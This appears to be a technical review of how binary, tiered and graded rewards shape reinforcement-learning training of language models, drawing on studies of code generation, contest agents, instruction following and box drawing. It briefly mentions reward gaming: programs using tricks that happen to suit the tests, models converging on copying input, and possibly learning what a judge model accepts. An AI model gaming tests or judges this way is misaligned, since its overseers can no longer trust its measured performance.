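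Under a binary reward, there is usually more than one best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that a model that always repeats one correct answer has the same expected reward as a model that spreads its probability over all the correct answers. A continuous reward can break such ties unhelpfully. If one correct output scores slightly higher than all the others, the only best policy is to produce that output every time. This difference would not show in the success rate on the training prompts, but it could affect how varied the model's answers are.

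### A safe strategy and a bold one

The harmless case assumes that the agent can be certain of winning gold. In a machine-learning contest it often can't be, because the leaderboard uses data that the agent can't see. Suppose it can choose between two strategies. The safe one, a well-tested standard model, always wins silver, which is worth 0.6. The bold one, an untried design, wins gold, which is worth 1, half the time and otherwise wins nothing.

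| Reward | Safe strategy | Bold strategy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0 | 0.5 | Bold |
| Tiered, silver = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Safe |
| Tiered, silver = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Bold |

Perfect training with silver at 0.6 produces an agent that never wins gold. With the gold-only reward, it produces an agent that wins gold half the time and has a 94% chance of at least one gold in four independent attempts at a contest. More compute can't close this gap, because the first agent's policy is already optimal under its reward.

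The tiered reward is the right one if the team values a guaranteed silver more than an even chance of gold, because the safe agent is then the better agent. It conflicts with the team's goal when the team rewards silver only to help the agent learn to reach gold, and judges the result by gold.

Lowering silver below 0.5 restores the preference for the bold strategy. In general, when a failed bold attempt earns nothing, silver has to be worth less than the bold strategy's chance of gold. The chance of gold needed can be high. Under the tiered reward of Zhou and colleagues, which gives 0.9 for silver and 0.4 for an uncompetitive entry, a bold strategy that ends in one of gold or an uncompetitive entry would have to win gold in more than five attempts out of six to beat a certain silver. Theories of tiered rewards therefore need a condition ensuring that the policy with the highest expected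 reward is also the one most likely to reach the top tier.

Limited capacity can create the same conflict even when no chance is involved. A model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, and improving on some prompts may make it worse on others. If the model could win either gold in half the contests and nothing in the rest, or silver in all of them, the numbers in the table would be the same.

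When a group has only two different rewards, GRPO's advantages don't depend on the size of the gap between them. Suppose the agent has almost settled on the safe strategy, and one attempt in a group of eight is bold. The bold attempt's advantage is 2.65 if it wins gold and −2.65 if it fails, whatever silver is worth between 0 and 1. Training therefore moves towards the bold strategy only if it wins gold more than half the time. If it wins gold 40% of the time and silver is worth 0.3, the bold strategy has the higher expected reward, but GRPO would still move away from it as long as bold attempts were rare. RLOO would move towards it, because the bold attempt's advantage would be 0.7 or −0.3, which averages 0.1.

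### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Some training recipes subtract a penalty when the model drifts away from its starting point. This changes the best policy even if gold is always within reach. The quantity to maximise becomes

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

where π is the trained model, π0 is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures drift. It is the average, over outputs of the trained model, of the logarithm of the output's new probability divided by its old one. The best policy has a simple form:

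π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimal policy π* multiplies each output y's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward r(y), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) derives this by rewriting the objective as β · (log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)), where π is the trained model. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists knew the result by 2007, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

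We can use the formula to calculate the effect of tiers on the earlier agent, which initially earns gold in 1% of attempts. The tiers are now worth 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, and β is 0.2.

| Result | Starting share | Boost, tiered | Best policy, tiered | Boost, gold-only | Best policy, gold-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 1 | 11% | 1 | 24% |
| Bronze | 30% | 4.5 | 26% | 1 | 12% |
| Silver | 9% | 20.1 | 35% | 1 | 4% |
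| Gold | 1% | 148.4 | 28% | 148.4 | 60% |

Both rewards boost gold equally, but the tiered reward also boosts bronze and silver, which start out far more common, so gold ends up with a smaller share of the probability. The tiered agent wins a medal in 89% of attempts, compared with 76% for the gold-only agent, but it wins less than half as many golds.

Part of the difference arises because drifting increases the tiered agent's reward less, so it stays closer to its starting point. If β is lowered to about 0.15 for the tiered reward, both agents drift equally far, and the tiered agent wins gold in about 49% of attempts. It remains 11 points behind the sparse agent because some of its drift goes toward winning bronze and silver. Reducing the bronze reward to 0.1 and silver to 0.2, with β back at 0.2, also helps, raising the gold rate to 53%. Comparing the two rewards at the same β therefore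 puts the tiered one at a disadvantage if only gold is measured.

The tiers' disadvantage shrinks as the penalty β gets smaller. At β = 0.1, gold reaches 84% with the tiers and over 99% without them, and at β = 0.05 it is above 99% under both. For a binary reward, Dymetman proves that as the penalty approaches zero, the best policy approaches the starting model restricted to its correct outputs. Among the policies that maximise the reward, a small penalty therefore favours one that keeps the starting model's variety.

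But a model with limited capacity may be unable to take that form. Dymetman illustrates the problem with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate policy succeeds 93% of the time and keeps the three correct outputs close to their original proportions. Another succeeds 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. If the penalty is small enough, the second policy scores higher, so weakening the penalty to get more correct outputs can make the outputs less varied.

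Many current training runs leave the penalty out. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,668 runs on mathematics problems, and its main recipe omits the penalty. Advocates of dropping it argue that it is too conservative for training models to reason at length. However, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most practical methods as still including such a penalty. Without one, the best policy in the example produces gold every time under either reward, and the starting shares affect only how hard that policy is to reach.

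## The case that graded rewards speed up learning but leave the ceiling unchanged

On one view, graded rewards speed up learning without raising the ceiling, because they give the model something to learn from before it can produce fully correct outputs. Once it can, rewarding only fully correct outputs works just as well, and both runs level off at about the same performance. The evidence comes mainly from code generation, where several teams have compared the pass-rate reward with the binary reward. The same policy is optimal under both rewards if the model can learn to solve every problem.

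If the model solves a problem in some of its attempts, the binary reward already separates correct programs from incorrect ones, and the pass-rate reward adds only a ranking of the failures. If the model never solves the problem, the binary reward is the same for every attempt in a group, so only the pass-rate reward gives the model anything to learn from. To raise the ceiling, the pass-rate reward would mainly have to turn problems the model never solves into problems it sometimes solves. In the pass-rate study by Li and colleagues, it did this no better than the binary reward.

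### The controlled comparison

The study trained three models on 3,521 programming exercises from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, then tested them on 403 more recent problems from the same collections. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to reason at length from a larger model's outputs. Qwen3-4B is a smaller reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers without long reasoning.

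Each run lasted 768 steps. At every step the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, so a full run produced about 786,000 programs and went through the training problems roughly 14 times. Training was strictly on-policy: every program came from the current version of the model and was used for only one update. Clipping then has no effect, and GRPO and RLOO differ only in how they compute advantages. The team also left out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, because that penalty can change which policy is best under a graded reward. Apart from the reward, all settings stayed the same.

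With the 7B reasoning model and GRPO, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training. The lead then shrank, and by the end the two runs were almost level at pass@1. The final scores, in percent and averaged over the test problems, were:

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reasoning model, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
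| 7B reasoning model, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The early lead was much weaker under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies differences between partly correct programs when fully correct ones are scarce. If half the programs in a group pass 40% of the tests and the other half pass 50%, GRPO gives that gap the same weight as a gap between failure and success, while RLOO gives it a tenth of that weight. So the speed-up, which both sides of the dispute tend to accept, depends partly on the algorithm.

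At pass@1, the binary and pass-rate rewards gave results within 0.3 points of each other in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, on Qwen3-4B, the binary reward led by 2.2 points. In all four comparisons, the binary reward led by 1.7 to 2.3 points at pass@16, and its lead grew steadily from pass@4 to pass@16. "Unchanged" is therefore a fair description of the ceiling at pass@1, but it may overstate how well the pass-rate reward does at pass@16.

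The pass@16 gaps are small, since two points on this test are about eight problems. For the 7B reasoning model with GRPO, the team counted which test problems each run solved at least once in 16 attempts. Both runs solved 216 and both failed 164. Of the other 23, the binary run alone solved 15 and the pass-rate run alone solved 8. If either run had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of these 23 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Four results in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although they are not fully independent because they use the same test problems.

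The same count on the training problems is the best evidence that models learn the same things from the two rewards. The runs had the same outcome on 97% of the problems: both solved 2,650 and both failed 774. Of the remaining 97, one run solved 52 and the other solved 45. The 774 shared failures matter most, because they stayed unsolved even though each problem came up about 14 times and the pass-rate reward could give credit for partial progress every time.

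The 97% figure would mean more with a baseline. Two runs with the same reward but different random seeds would also differ on some problems, and the study doesn't report how many. If they differed on close to 3%, the choice of reward would have made no detectable difference to which problems the model learned to solve.

### Two attempts to improve the reward

A plain pass rate counts every test equally, so a program can score well by passing many easy tests. Li and colleagues therefore tried a version that gives harder tests more weight:

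reward = (sum of the weights of the passed tests) / (sum of all weights)

The idea comes from *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a reasoning model. Its developers drew on the scoring at the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for parts of a problem. They had several models attempt each problem and sorted its tests into difficulty levels by how often the attempts passed them. In a strict scheme, a program earned a level's points only if it passed every test in that level and all easier levels. In a soft scheme, it earned an equal share of a level's points for each test it passed.

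Li and colleagues sorted the tests into easy, medium and hard using the pass rates of three models. With the 7B reasoning model and GRPO, the reweighted reward reached 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16, slightly below the plain pass-rate reward on both. They describe the reweighted reward as a best-effort approximation of Xiaomi's method, because Xiaomi did not publish some key details. It resembles the soft scheme. They did not test the strict scheme, which is closer to a set of medals.

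The other variant used the pass-rate reward for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the remaining 512. If partial credit helps early in training but hurts later, this schedule should have kept the benefit and avoided the harm. It finished at 40.6% and 57.8%, nearly the same as the binary reward alone. The pass-rate reward's pass@16 deficit had disappeared, which suggests that its cause was reversible, but the early help had left no lasting gain. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), however, reports faster and steadier progress from a similar schedule, with 100 steps of per-test reward followed by a binary reward, on a task where full success was rare at the start.

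Li and colleagues conclude that the performance ceiling in code generation is "not dictated by reward density or weighting schemes". Something more basic must set it, and they looked for the cause in the direction of the updates.

### Why partial credit led nowhere

They first ruled out the simple explanation that the pass rate is nearly binary in practice, as it would be if the tests for a problem were so closely related that programs tended to pass all of them or none. Among the groups that were not flat, 77.5% contained three or more different rewards, and 47.2% of the programs in these groups scored strictly between 0 and 1.

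The team next measured whether an update based on partial credit makes correct programs more likely. They took an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from the GRPO run with the pass-rate reward. They selected problems on which none of its 16 programs was correct, where partial credit should help most. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, then wrote solutions to these problems, and the team kept the 392 problems for which one of its solutions passed every test. They used that solution as a reference and did not train on it.

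For each problem, they made one very small update from the group of 16 programs and recorded the change in the log-probability of the reference solution y*:

Δ = log π′(y*) − log π(y*)

Here π is the model before the update and π′ the model after it. A positive Δ means that the update moved the model towards the reference. For a small step of size η, a first-order approximation makes clear what Δ depends on:

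Δ ≈ η · Σ A(i) · ⟨g(i), g*⟩

A(i) is the advantage of program i, g(i) is the gradient of its log-probability, and g* is the gradient for the reference. The product ⟨g(i), g*⟩ measures how much the reference's log-probability rises when program i becomes more likely. Because GRPO's advantages sum to zero, Δ is positive only if the programs with higher pass rates also have gradients that agree more with the reference's. Δ is not positive if all 16 programs' gradients agree with it equally.

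In the experiment, Δ clustered tightly around zero. Under the binary reward it would have been exactly zero, because every response within each of these groups gets the same reward. The pass-rate reward therefore let the model learn from these groups, but it learned almost nothing about the reference solution.

To check that the probe could detect progress, the team added a rewritten version of the reference to each group and gave it a reward of 1. Δ then rose noticeably under both rewards. Some rise was inevitable, since the added program was a paraphrase of the solution being measured. The result confirms that the probe works, but it doesn't show how much the model would learn from a correct program it wrote itself.

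The probe could miss some improvements. Most programming problems have many correct solutions, and an update could bring the model closer to one the probe doesn't test. The researchers acknowledge that a single step also can't show whether tiny gains add up over hundreds of steps. The result is also hard to reconcile with the pass-rate run's early lead, because the checkpoint comes from early in that run. The model may have been learning general habits, such as writing code that runs without errors. This would raise its success rate on easier problems without making the solution to any particular hard problem more likely.

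### Partly correct programs that pull in different directions

A total near zero can mean that every program in the group had little effect, or that large effects cancelled out. To find out which, Li and colleagues repeated the probe one program at a time on 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, learning from some programs made the reference more likely and learning from others made it less likely, so the updates opposed each other.

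One of their examples shows how this can happen. The task is to replace each whole number in a grid with the product of all the others, keeping only the remainder after division by 12,345. One program multiplied the entire grid into a single enormous number and then divided it by each entry. This gives the right answers but is far too slow on large grids, and the program passed 84% of the tests before it began to run out of time. An efficient solution has to avoid the division, because division doesn't work reliably on remainders. Another program in the group was closer to the correct solution but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. The pass-rate reward made the first approach more likely and the second less likely, although the second needed only a correction and the first had to be replaced.

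To estimate how common such cases are, the team used DeepSeek-R1 to compare every failed program on the 392 problems with the reference and identify why it failed. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the reference and a small patch could plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow, or relied on tricks that happened to suit the tests. On 318 problems, the failed programs included both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program had a higher pass rate than the best-scoring helpful one.

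In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one. Training on such a group reinforces a bad approach and discourages a good one.

When the researchers repeated the analysis with other instructions and with a second judge, GPT-5.4, the share of reversed rankings stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%, but the share of groups with conflicting advantages fell as low as 21.5%. The original instructions included each program's pass rate, and removing that information alone reduced the share of groups with conflicting advantages from 57.4% to 41.9%.

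The pass rate may still be a useful guide despite both figures. In almost two thirds of the mixed groups, the best helpful program scored at least as well as the best harmful one. A conflict also requires only one misjudged program of each kind among 16, so even a fairly good measure of progress would produce many conflicts. And the labels depend on a single reference, so a program with a different core algorithm counts as harmful even if that algorithm could be made to work. Still, the analysis shows that the errors are frequent enough to explain much of the cancellation seen in the probe.

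### Trials by other teams

Mistral, a French AI company, had reported a similar result a year earlier. *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning models, lists partial credit for code among the ideas that did not work. Mistral's usual reward for code gave 0.1 for correct formatting and another 0.9 if the program passed all 20 randomly chosen tests. The alternative reward was proportional to the fraction of tests passed. Mistral compared the two on a 24-billion-parameter model, more than three times as large as any in the study by Li and colleagues.

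Mistral's training system discards flat groups. With the proportional reward, it discarded a third as much data, which made training faster. After 250 steps, however, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, and the length of its outputs had grown more slowly. According to the report, partial rewards may give a false signal to incorrect solutions and react too strongly to small differences between programs. Li and colleagues later tested a similar explanation.

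The Mistral trial is weak evidence about the ceiling. It compares the rewards after an equal number of steps, but a step with the proportional reward needed fewer generated programs, so that run had probably used less compute when it finished 2% behind. Elsewhere in the report, Mistral finds that reward rises roughly with the logarithm of output length, so the model with shorter outputs may have been at an earlier stage of its development. The trial lasted only 250 steps, which is too short to tell whether it was.

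In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the pass-rate reward on a model with 8 billion parameters that could revise each program up to three times after seeing the test results. With the binary reward, 60% to 70% of groups were typically flat, and the pass-rate reward reduced this share substantially. But the pass-rate reward led to a lower final pass@1 than the binary reward on LiveCodeBench (29.6% against 30.5%) and on problems from the contest site Codeforces (29.4% against 31.6%). It was ahead on two of the three other test scores, by less than half a point. When the researchers gave more weight to rarely passed tests, corrected for large numbers of similar tests and added a binary reward for full success, the combined reward beat the plain binary reward on all five scores.

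Software-engineering tasks show a similar split. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that training on the raw pass rate collapsed. Several repaired versions only matched the binary reward on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but their own recalibrated reward beat the binary reward, scoring 38.30% against 34.63% at pass@1. These exceptions don't weaken the case against the raw pass rate, but they count against the broader claim that no weighting of the tests can raise final performance.

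### How far the result reaches

Li and colleagues studied models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on contest-style Python problems. They kept the learning rate and other settings fixed so that only the reward would differ. This makes the comparison clean, but a graded reward may work best with different settings. They compared final scores and did not fit curves to estimate the score each run was approaching.

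The conflict between helpful and harmful programs arises because GRPO and RLOO both compare each program only with the others in its group. PPO uses a value model and might handle partial credit differently, but the study doesn't test it.

The choice of tasks is probably the result's main limitation. The binary runs could catch up only because the models already solved some of the problems. A model that starts with no successes learns nothing from a binary reward, so a run with a graded reward that leads to even a few correct outputs would finish higher.

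## The case that graded rewards raise the ceiling

Two claims support the view that graded rewards raise the ceiling. The first is that a model that almost never produces a top output may learn nothing from a top-only reward, so the run ends close to where it started. The second is that a threshold discards information when quality varies by degree. For example, a reward for bounding boxes that overlap an object by more than half gives a sloppy box and a perfect one the same score, so it doesn't train the model to improve on the sloppy one. Either claim could hold without the other, and different experiments bear on each.

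### Agents rewarded only for gold

The medal contests of Zhou and colleagues test whether a top-only reward can get training started. Running an agent's code on real contest data took over three minutes on average, so the team had language models write 848 small practice contests with 50 to 200 data samples each. This cut the running time to about 14 seconds. For each contest, a program trained several baseline methods of increasing complexity, and their scores set the thresholds for the median and the medals. In a contest on classifying road damage in blurred photographs, silver required a score of 0.55 and gold required 0.68.

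Both rewards give up to 0.1 for format, depending on the share of steps in which the agent puts its reasoning inside the required tags. The tiered reward gives another 0.3 for a valid file and the remaining 0.6 for passing the median and medal thresholds, while the gold-only reward gives the remaining 0.9 for gold.

The team tested the trained agents on 22 real Kaggle contests and gave the results as percentages. In numbers of contests, they are:

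| Model size | Reward | Valid file | Above median | Gold | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Gold-only | 13 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 billion | Tiered | 14 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 14 billion | Gold-only | 17 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 14 billion | Tiered | 17 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 billion | Gold-only | 19 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 30 billion | Tiered | 22 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

The gap is largest for the biggest model, which beat the median human entry in eight of 22 contests (36.4%) with tiers and four (18.2%) with the gold-only reward. Suppose the tiered agent beat the median in the same four contests as the gold-only agent and in four more, which is the most favourable case for the tiers. If each of those four extra contests was equally likely to go to either agent, one agent would take all four by chance about one time in eight. At 14 billion parameters, the agents differ by a single medal, and the gold-only agent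 beat the median more often.

Across the three sizes, the tiered agents won 16 medals to the gold-only agents' 10, and they were ahead at every size. They also won 10 golds to 6, so even a team that cared only about gold would have had no reason to prefer the gold-only reward. The tiers probably helped, but the numbers are too small to say by how much. Zhou and colleagues report only one trained agent for each size and reward, so it's unclear how much two runs with the same reward would differ.

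The three models won 3, 4 and 3 medals both before and after gold-only training, which fits the claim that learning never started. The format bonus may have contributed. If an agent wins gold in 5% of attempts, 81% of groups of four contain no gold, and in those groups the rewards differ only because of how the attempts use tags. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which gives that small difference as much weight as a large one, so many of the updates may have taught the agent little besides how to use tags.

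The experiment can't separate the effect of the medal tiers from that of the credit for a valid file. At 30 billion parameters, the tiered agent submitted a valid file in all 22 contests and the gold-only agent in 19, which could account for some of the extra medals. Training also lasted only 100 steps, and a gold-only run might improve sharply with more.

### Tasks with a known starting chance

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, chose tasks so simple that they could measure a model's chance of success before training and change it on purpose. In one task, the model has to produce a particular film quotation. The top-only reward is 1 if the quotation appears in the output, less a deduction of up to half for extra text. The graded reward uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions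 and substitutions that turn one string into another:

reward = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer string)

For example, turning "kitten" into "sitting" takes three edits, so "kitten" would earn 1 − 3/7 ≈ 0.57 if "sitting" were the target.

The other task is a single problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). Setting the first factor to zero gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51. Both sets include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. For the graded reward, a judge model checked for five steps along this route, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later steps earned more to keep the model from stopping at the early ones. The answer 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6, and only 117 earned 1.

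These are the success rates of the unmodified models before and after training:

| Task | Model | Before | Top-only reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation | Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quotation | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME problem | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

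The graded reward made a large difference for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and on the AIME problem. With the top-only reward, that model produced the quotation about 20 times as often after training as before, so it may have been only beginning to learn when the run stopped. Its training curve looked flat, however, and Clay and colleagues describe it as failing entirely. The starting chance of success doesn't alone decide the outcome. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% and learned the quotation from the top-only reward, after about 40 steps without visible progress, while a model that started at 3.9% on the AIME problem stalled near 10%.

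The paper presents these results as evidence against the common view that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do given many attempts. The figures support a narrower conclusion, because the 1.7-billion-parameter model could already produce the quotation given enough attempts. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts has a pass@1000 of about 99%. Qwen3-8B, which did not produce the quotation once in 10,000 samples, did not learn it with either reward.

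Another result counts against the graded reward. The team first trained some copies of the models on the correct output, which raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's starting chance of getting the quotation right to 14%. This copy then reached 98.7% with the top-only reward but ended lower with the graded one, probably because an almost perfect quotation earned almost the full reward.

The team also trained copies to avoid the correct output. On the AIME problem, one such copy raised its average graded reward to about 0.6 without giving the right answer in any of 128 test samples. Clay and colleagues see this as partial relearning, since the model was completing intermediate steps again. But an output can earn at most 0.6 without the right answer, so once the average reached about 0.6, almost every attempt was earning the same reward, and rewards within each group again barely differed.

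In both tasks, the researchers tested the model on exactly what it had trained on, and they designed the AIME reward around one problem whose solution they already knew. The experiments show that a graded reward can get a stalled run learning again, but not how often a reward designed for thousands of varied problems would do so.

A graded reward can also fail to get training started. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with only 3 million parameters to find the shortest path through mazes written as text. Half the reward was for ending closer to the goal, and half was for reaching it by a short route. Before reinforcement learning, different versions of the model found a shortest path in about 0.01% to 1% of attempts. Starting from the weakest versions, GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably within 5,000 steps,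 even though attempts that fell short of the goal earned partial credit. The team's own algorithm, TailRL, did learn from the same starting points because it gives extra weight to rare high rewards.

### What a threshold leaves out

The same researchers ran the clearest test of whether a threshold discards useful information. An image network, not a language model, had to draw a box around an object in a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection. It chose the box's centre, width and height from 50 possible values each, and the reward was how much its box overlapped the correct one.

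TailRL treats a continuous reward as a whole series of pass marks. Let P(r > τ) be the probability that an output's reward r exceeds the pass mark τ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward, which GRPO and RLOO aim to raise, is the average of this probability over all pass marks:

expected reward = ∫₀¹ P(r > τ) dτ

TailRL averages the logarithm of the probability instead:

TailRL objective = ∫₀¹ log P(r > τ) dτ

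With the logarithm, raising the chance of passing a hard mark from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising the chance of passing an easy one from 50% to 100%. In practice, the algorithm splits the credit for each pass mark equally among the outputs in the group that exceed it. Three boxes with overlaps of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 get credits of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.57 before the algorithm subtracts their average. The best box gets much of its credit from the pass marks between 0.6 and 0.9, which only it exceeds.

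With a binary reward, all pass marks between 0 and 1 amount to the same test, and TailRL becomes an older algorithm called MaxRL, which maximises the logarithm of the success rate. This let the researchers compare continuous and binary rewards under essentially the same algorithm. They trained with three rewards: the overlap itself, a binary reward for an overlap above 0.5, and a binary reward for an overlap above 0.75. The table gives the approximate share of test images on which the predicted box met each standard.

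| Reward in training | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, above 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Binary, above 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Continuous | 78% | 63% | 39% |

Each binary reward produced a model that was good up to that reward's threshold and much weaker above it. As the number of boxes sampled per image grew, the binary runs levelled off on the stricter standards, while the continuous run kept improving.

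However, the binary rewards did as well as the continuous reward at or below their own thresholds. For example, training for an overlap above 0.75 did as well at that standard as training on the full overlap. This agrees with the code-generation experiments, where researchers reward the model only for passing every test and judge it by the same standard. The continuous reward has an advantage when quality above the threshold matters. A team could also raise the threshold, but nobody in this experiment trained on a binary reward for an overlap above 0.9, so it's unclear whether such a run would have matched the continuous run's 39% or failed to start learning.

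The test also doesn't show whether GRPO and RLOO would benefit in the same way. When Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained these algorithms with the full overlap as the reward, both ended below TailRL, even though they used 1,024 boxes per image and TailRL used 16. Both also trailed at the 0.5 standard, where MaxRL with a binary reward had matched TailRL. So on that standard, a binary reward with a better-suited algorithm seems to have beaten a continuous reward with the usual ones.

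The same team found a more extreme case in code optimisation. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters had to rewrite slow C++ programs to run faster. The reward for a correct program was its speed-up, so a program that ran three times as fast received 3. An incorrect program received 0, and copying the input reliably gave 1. At the start, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster.

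GRPO and RLOO both converged on copying the input. More than 98% of their outputs were correct by then, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was on average no faster than the input. TailRL raised the average reward to 2.92, and its best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the input. Copying was therefore far from the best policy even by average reward, which GRPO and RLOO are meant to maximise. The continuous reward contained the information needed to do better, but those two algorithms did not use it.

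### Near misses on strict tasks

In many tasks, an output can miss a strict standard for success by a little or a lot. In *ScopeIF*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow instructions with several precise constraints, such as a word limit for every paragraph, and compared three rewards. The strictest was 1 if the reply satisfied every constraint and 0 otherwise. The second was the share of constraints satisfied. The third, the most finely graded, also measured how badly the reply broke the constraints it failed.

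Suppose a reply satisfies three of four constraints, and the fourth asks for 80 to 120 words but the reply has 140. The overshoot is 20 words. The method divides this by the middle of the allowed range, 100, to get a violation of 0.2, and the partial credit is

exp(−3 × 0.2) = 0.55

If a reply satisfies three of four constraints and earns 0.55 partial credit on the fourth, the strict reward is 0, the share of constraints satisfied is 0.75, and the full graded reward is (3 + 0.55)/4 = 0.89. If a reply breaks several constraints, the method averages their partial credits and adds the average only once, so near misses together can't count for more than one satisfied constraint.

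The researchers tested the models on 1,000 new instructions. These are the shares of replies that satisfied every constraint:

| Reward | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| All constraints or nothing | 10.5% | 14.2% |
| Share of constraints satisfied | 12.8% | 17.7% |
| Share satisfied plus averaged partial credit | 15.3% | 19.6% |
| Plain average of all credits | 14.1% | 16.0% |

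This is better evidence than the medal contests because the test is much larger. At both model sizes, the finest reward beat the strict one by about 50 instructions on the same measure that the strict reward optimises. With the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the gain came just from counting satisfied constraints. The method of combining partial credits also mattered. A plain average can score two near misses above one satisfied constraint and one badly broken one, and the larger model did worse with this method than with no credit for near misses.

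GPT-OSS-120B judged the replies to these instructions in both training and testing, so some of the gain could come from learning what this judge accepts. The finest reward also led on IFBench, a public benchmark that checks constraints with code. With that reward, 49.7% of the smaller model's replies were fully successful, against 47.7% with the strict reward. For the larger model, the shares were 53.7% and 45.7%. Compared with the team's own test, the lead was narrower for the smaller model and wider for the larger one.

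The results don't establish a higher ceiling, because the training curves had not levelled off when training ended, after one pass through about 17,000 instructions. The finest reward had the highest average score over three public benchmarks throughout, by a wider margin with the smaller model than with the larger one, and its score was still rising at the end. With more training, the strict run might have caught up, as the binary runs did in code generation.

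In another comparison, graded rewards produced a gain for one model and none for another. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, removed two, four, six or eight paragraphs from long documents and trained models to put them back in the right order. Under the graded reward, an exact reconstruction earned 1, any other ordering that used every paragraph once earned the share of paragraphs in the right place, and an invalid answer earned 0. The top-only version rewarded only exact reconstructions.

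Xiao and colleagues compared the two rewards by average score on RULER, a benchmark of tasks with very long inputs. The rewards led to similar scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the top-only reward led to significantly lower scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. The researchers suggest that scarce rewards made training unstable.

The task may explain why the difference wasn't larger. With two missing paragraphs, an ordering is either completely right or completely wrong, so the two rewards are identical. These documents made up about a fifth of the training set and came first, because the number of missing paragraphs rose from two to eight during training. By the time the model had to order eight paragraphs, which a random guess gets right once in 40,320 tries, it had practised on easier versions. Training on easier tasks first can give a model the early successes it needs to learn from a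 top-only reward.

The Qwen model was also sensitive to other changes. Even with the graded reward, its RULER score fell from 68.9 before training to about 65 when the researchers trained it on smaller sets with a fixed number of missing paragraphs. Its poor result with the top-only reward may therefore reflect a fragile training setup more than a general limit of such rewards. RULER also measures how well the training carries over to other tasks, not how well the model reconstructs documents.

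### Similarity to a known solution

When checking whether an output fully succeeds takes a lot of computation, the reward can instead measure how similar the output is to a known solution. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in public software projects. Running each project's tests would have taken a lot of computation, and many projects had no ready environment to run them in. So the reward was the similarity between the model's code change and the one the developers had accepted, scored from 0 to 1 by a standard text-comparison tool. An output in the wrong format got −1.

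The team compared this continuous reward with one given only for exact matches. The continuous reward led to better repairs, while the exact-match reward was still close to zero at the end of training. Their main run produced more than 800,000 outputs, with 512 in each of its 1,600 steps.

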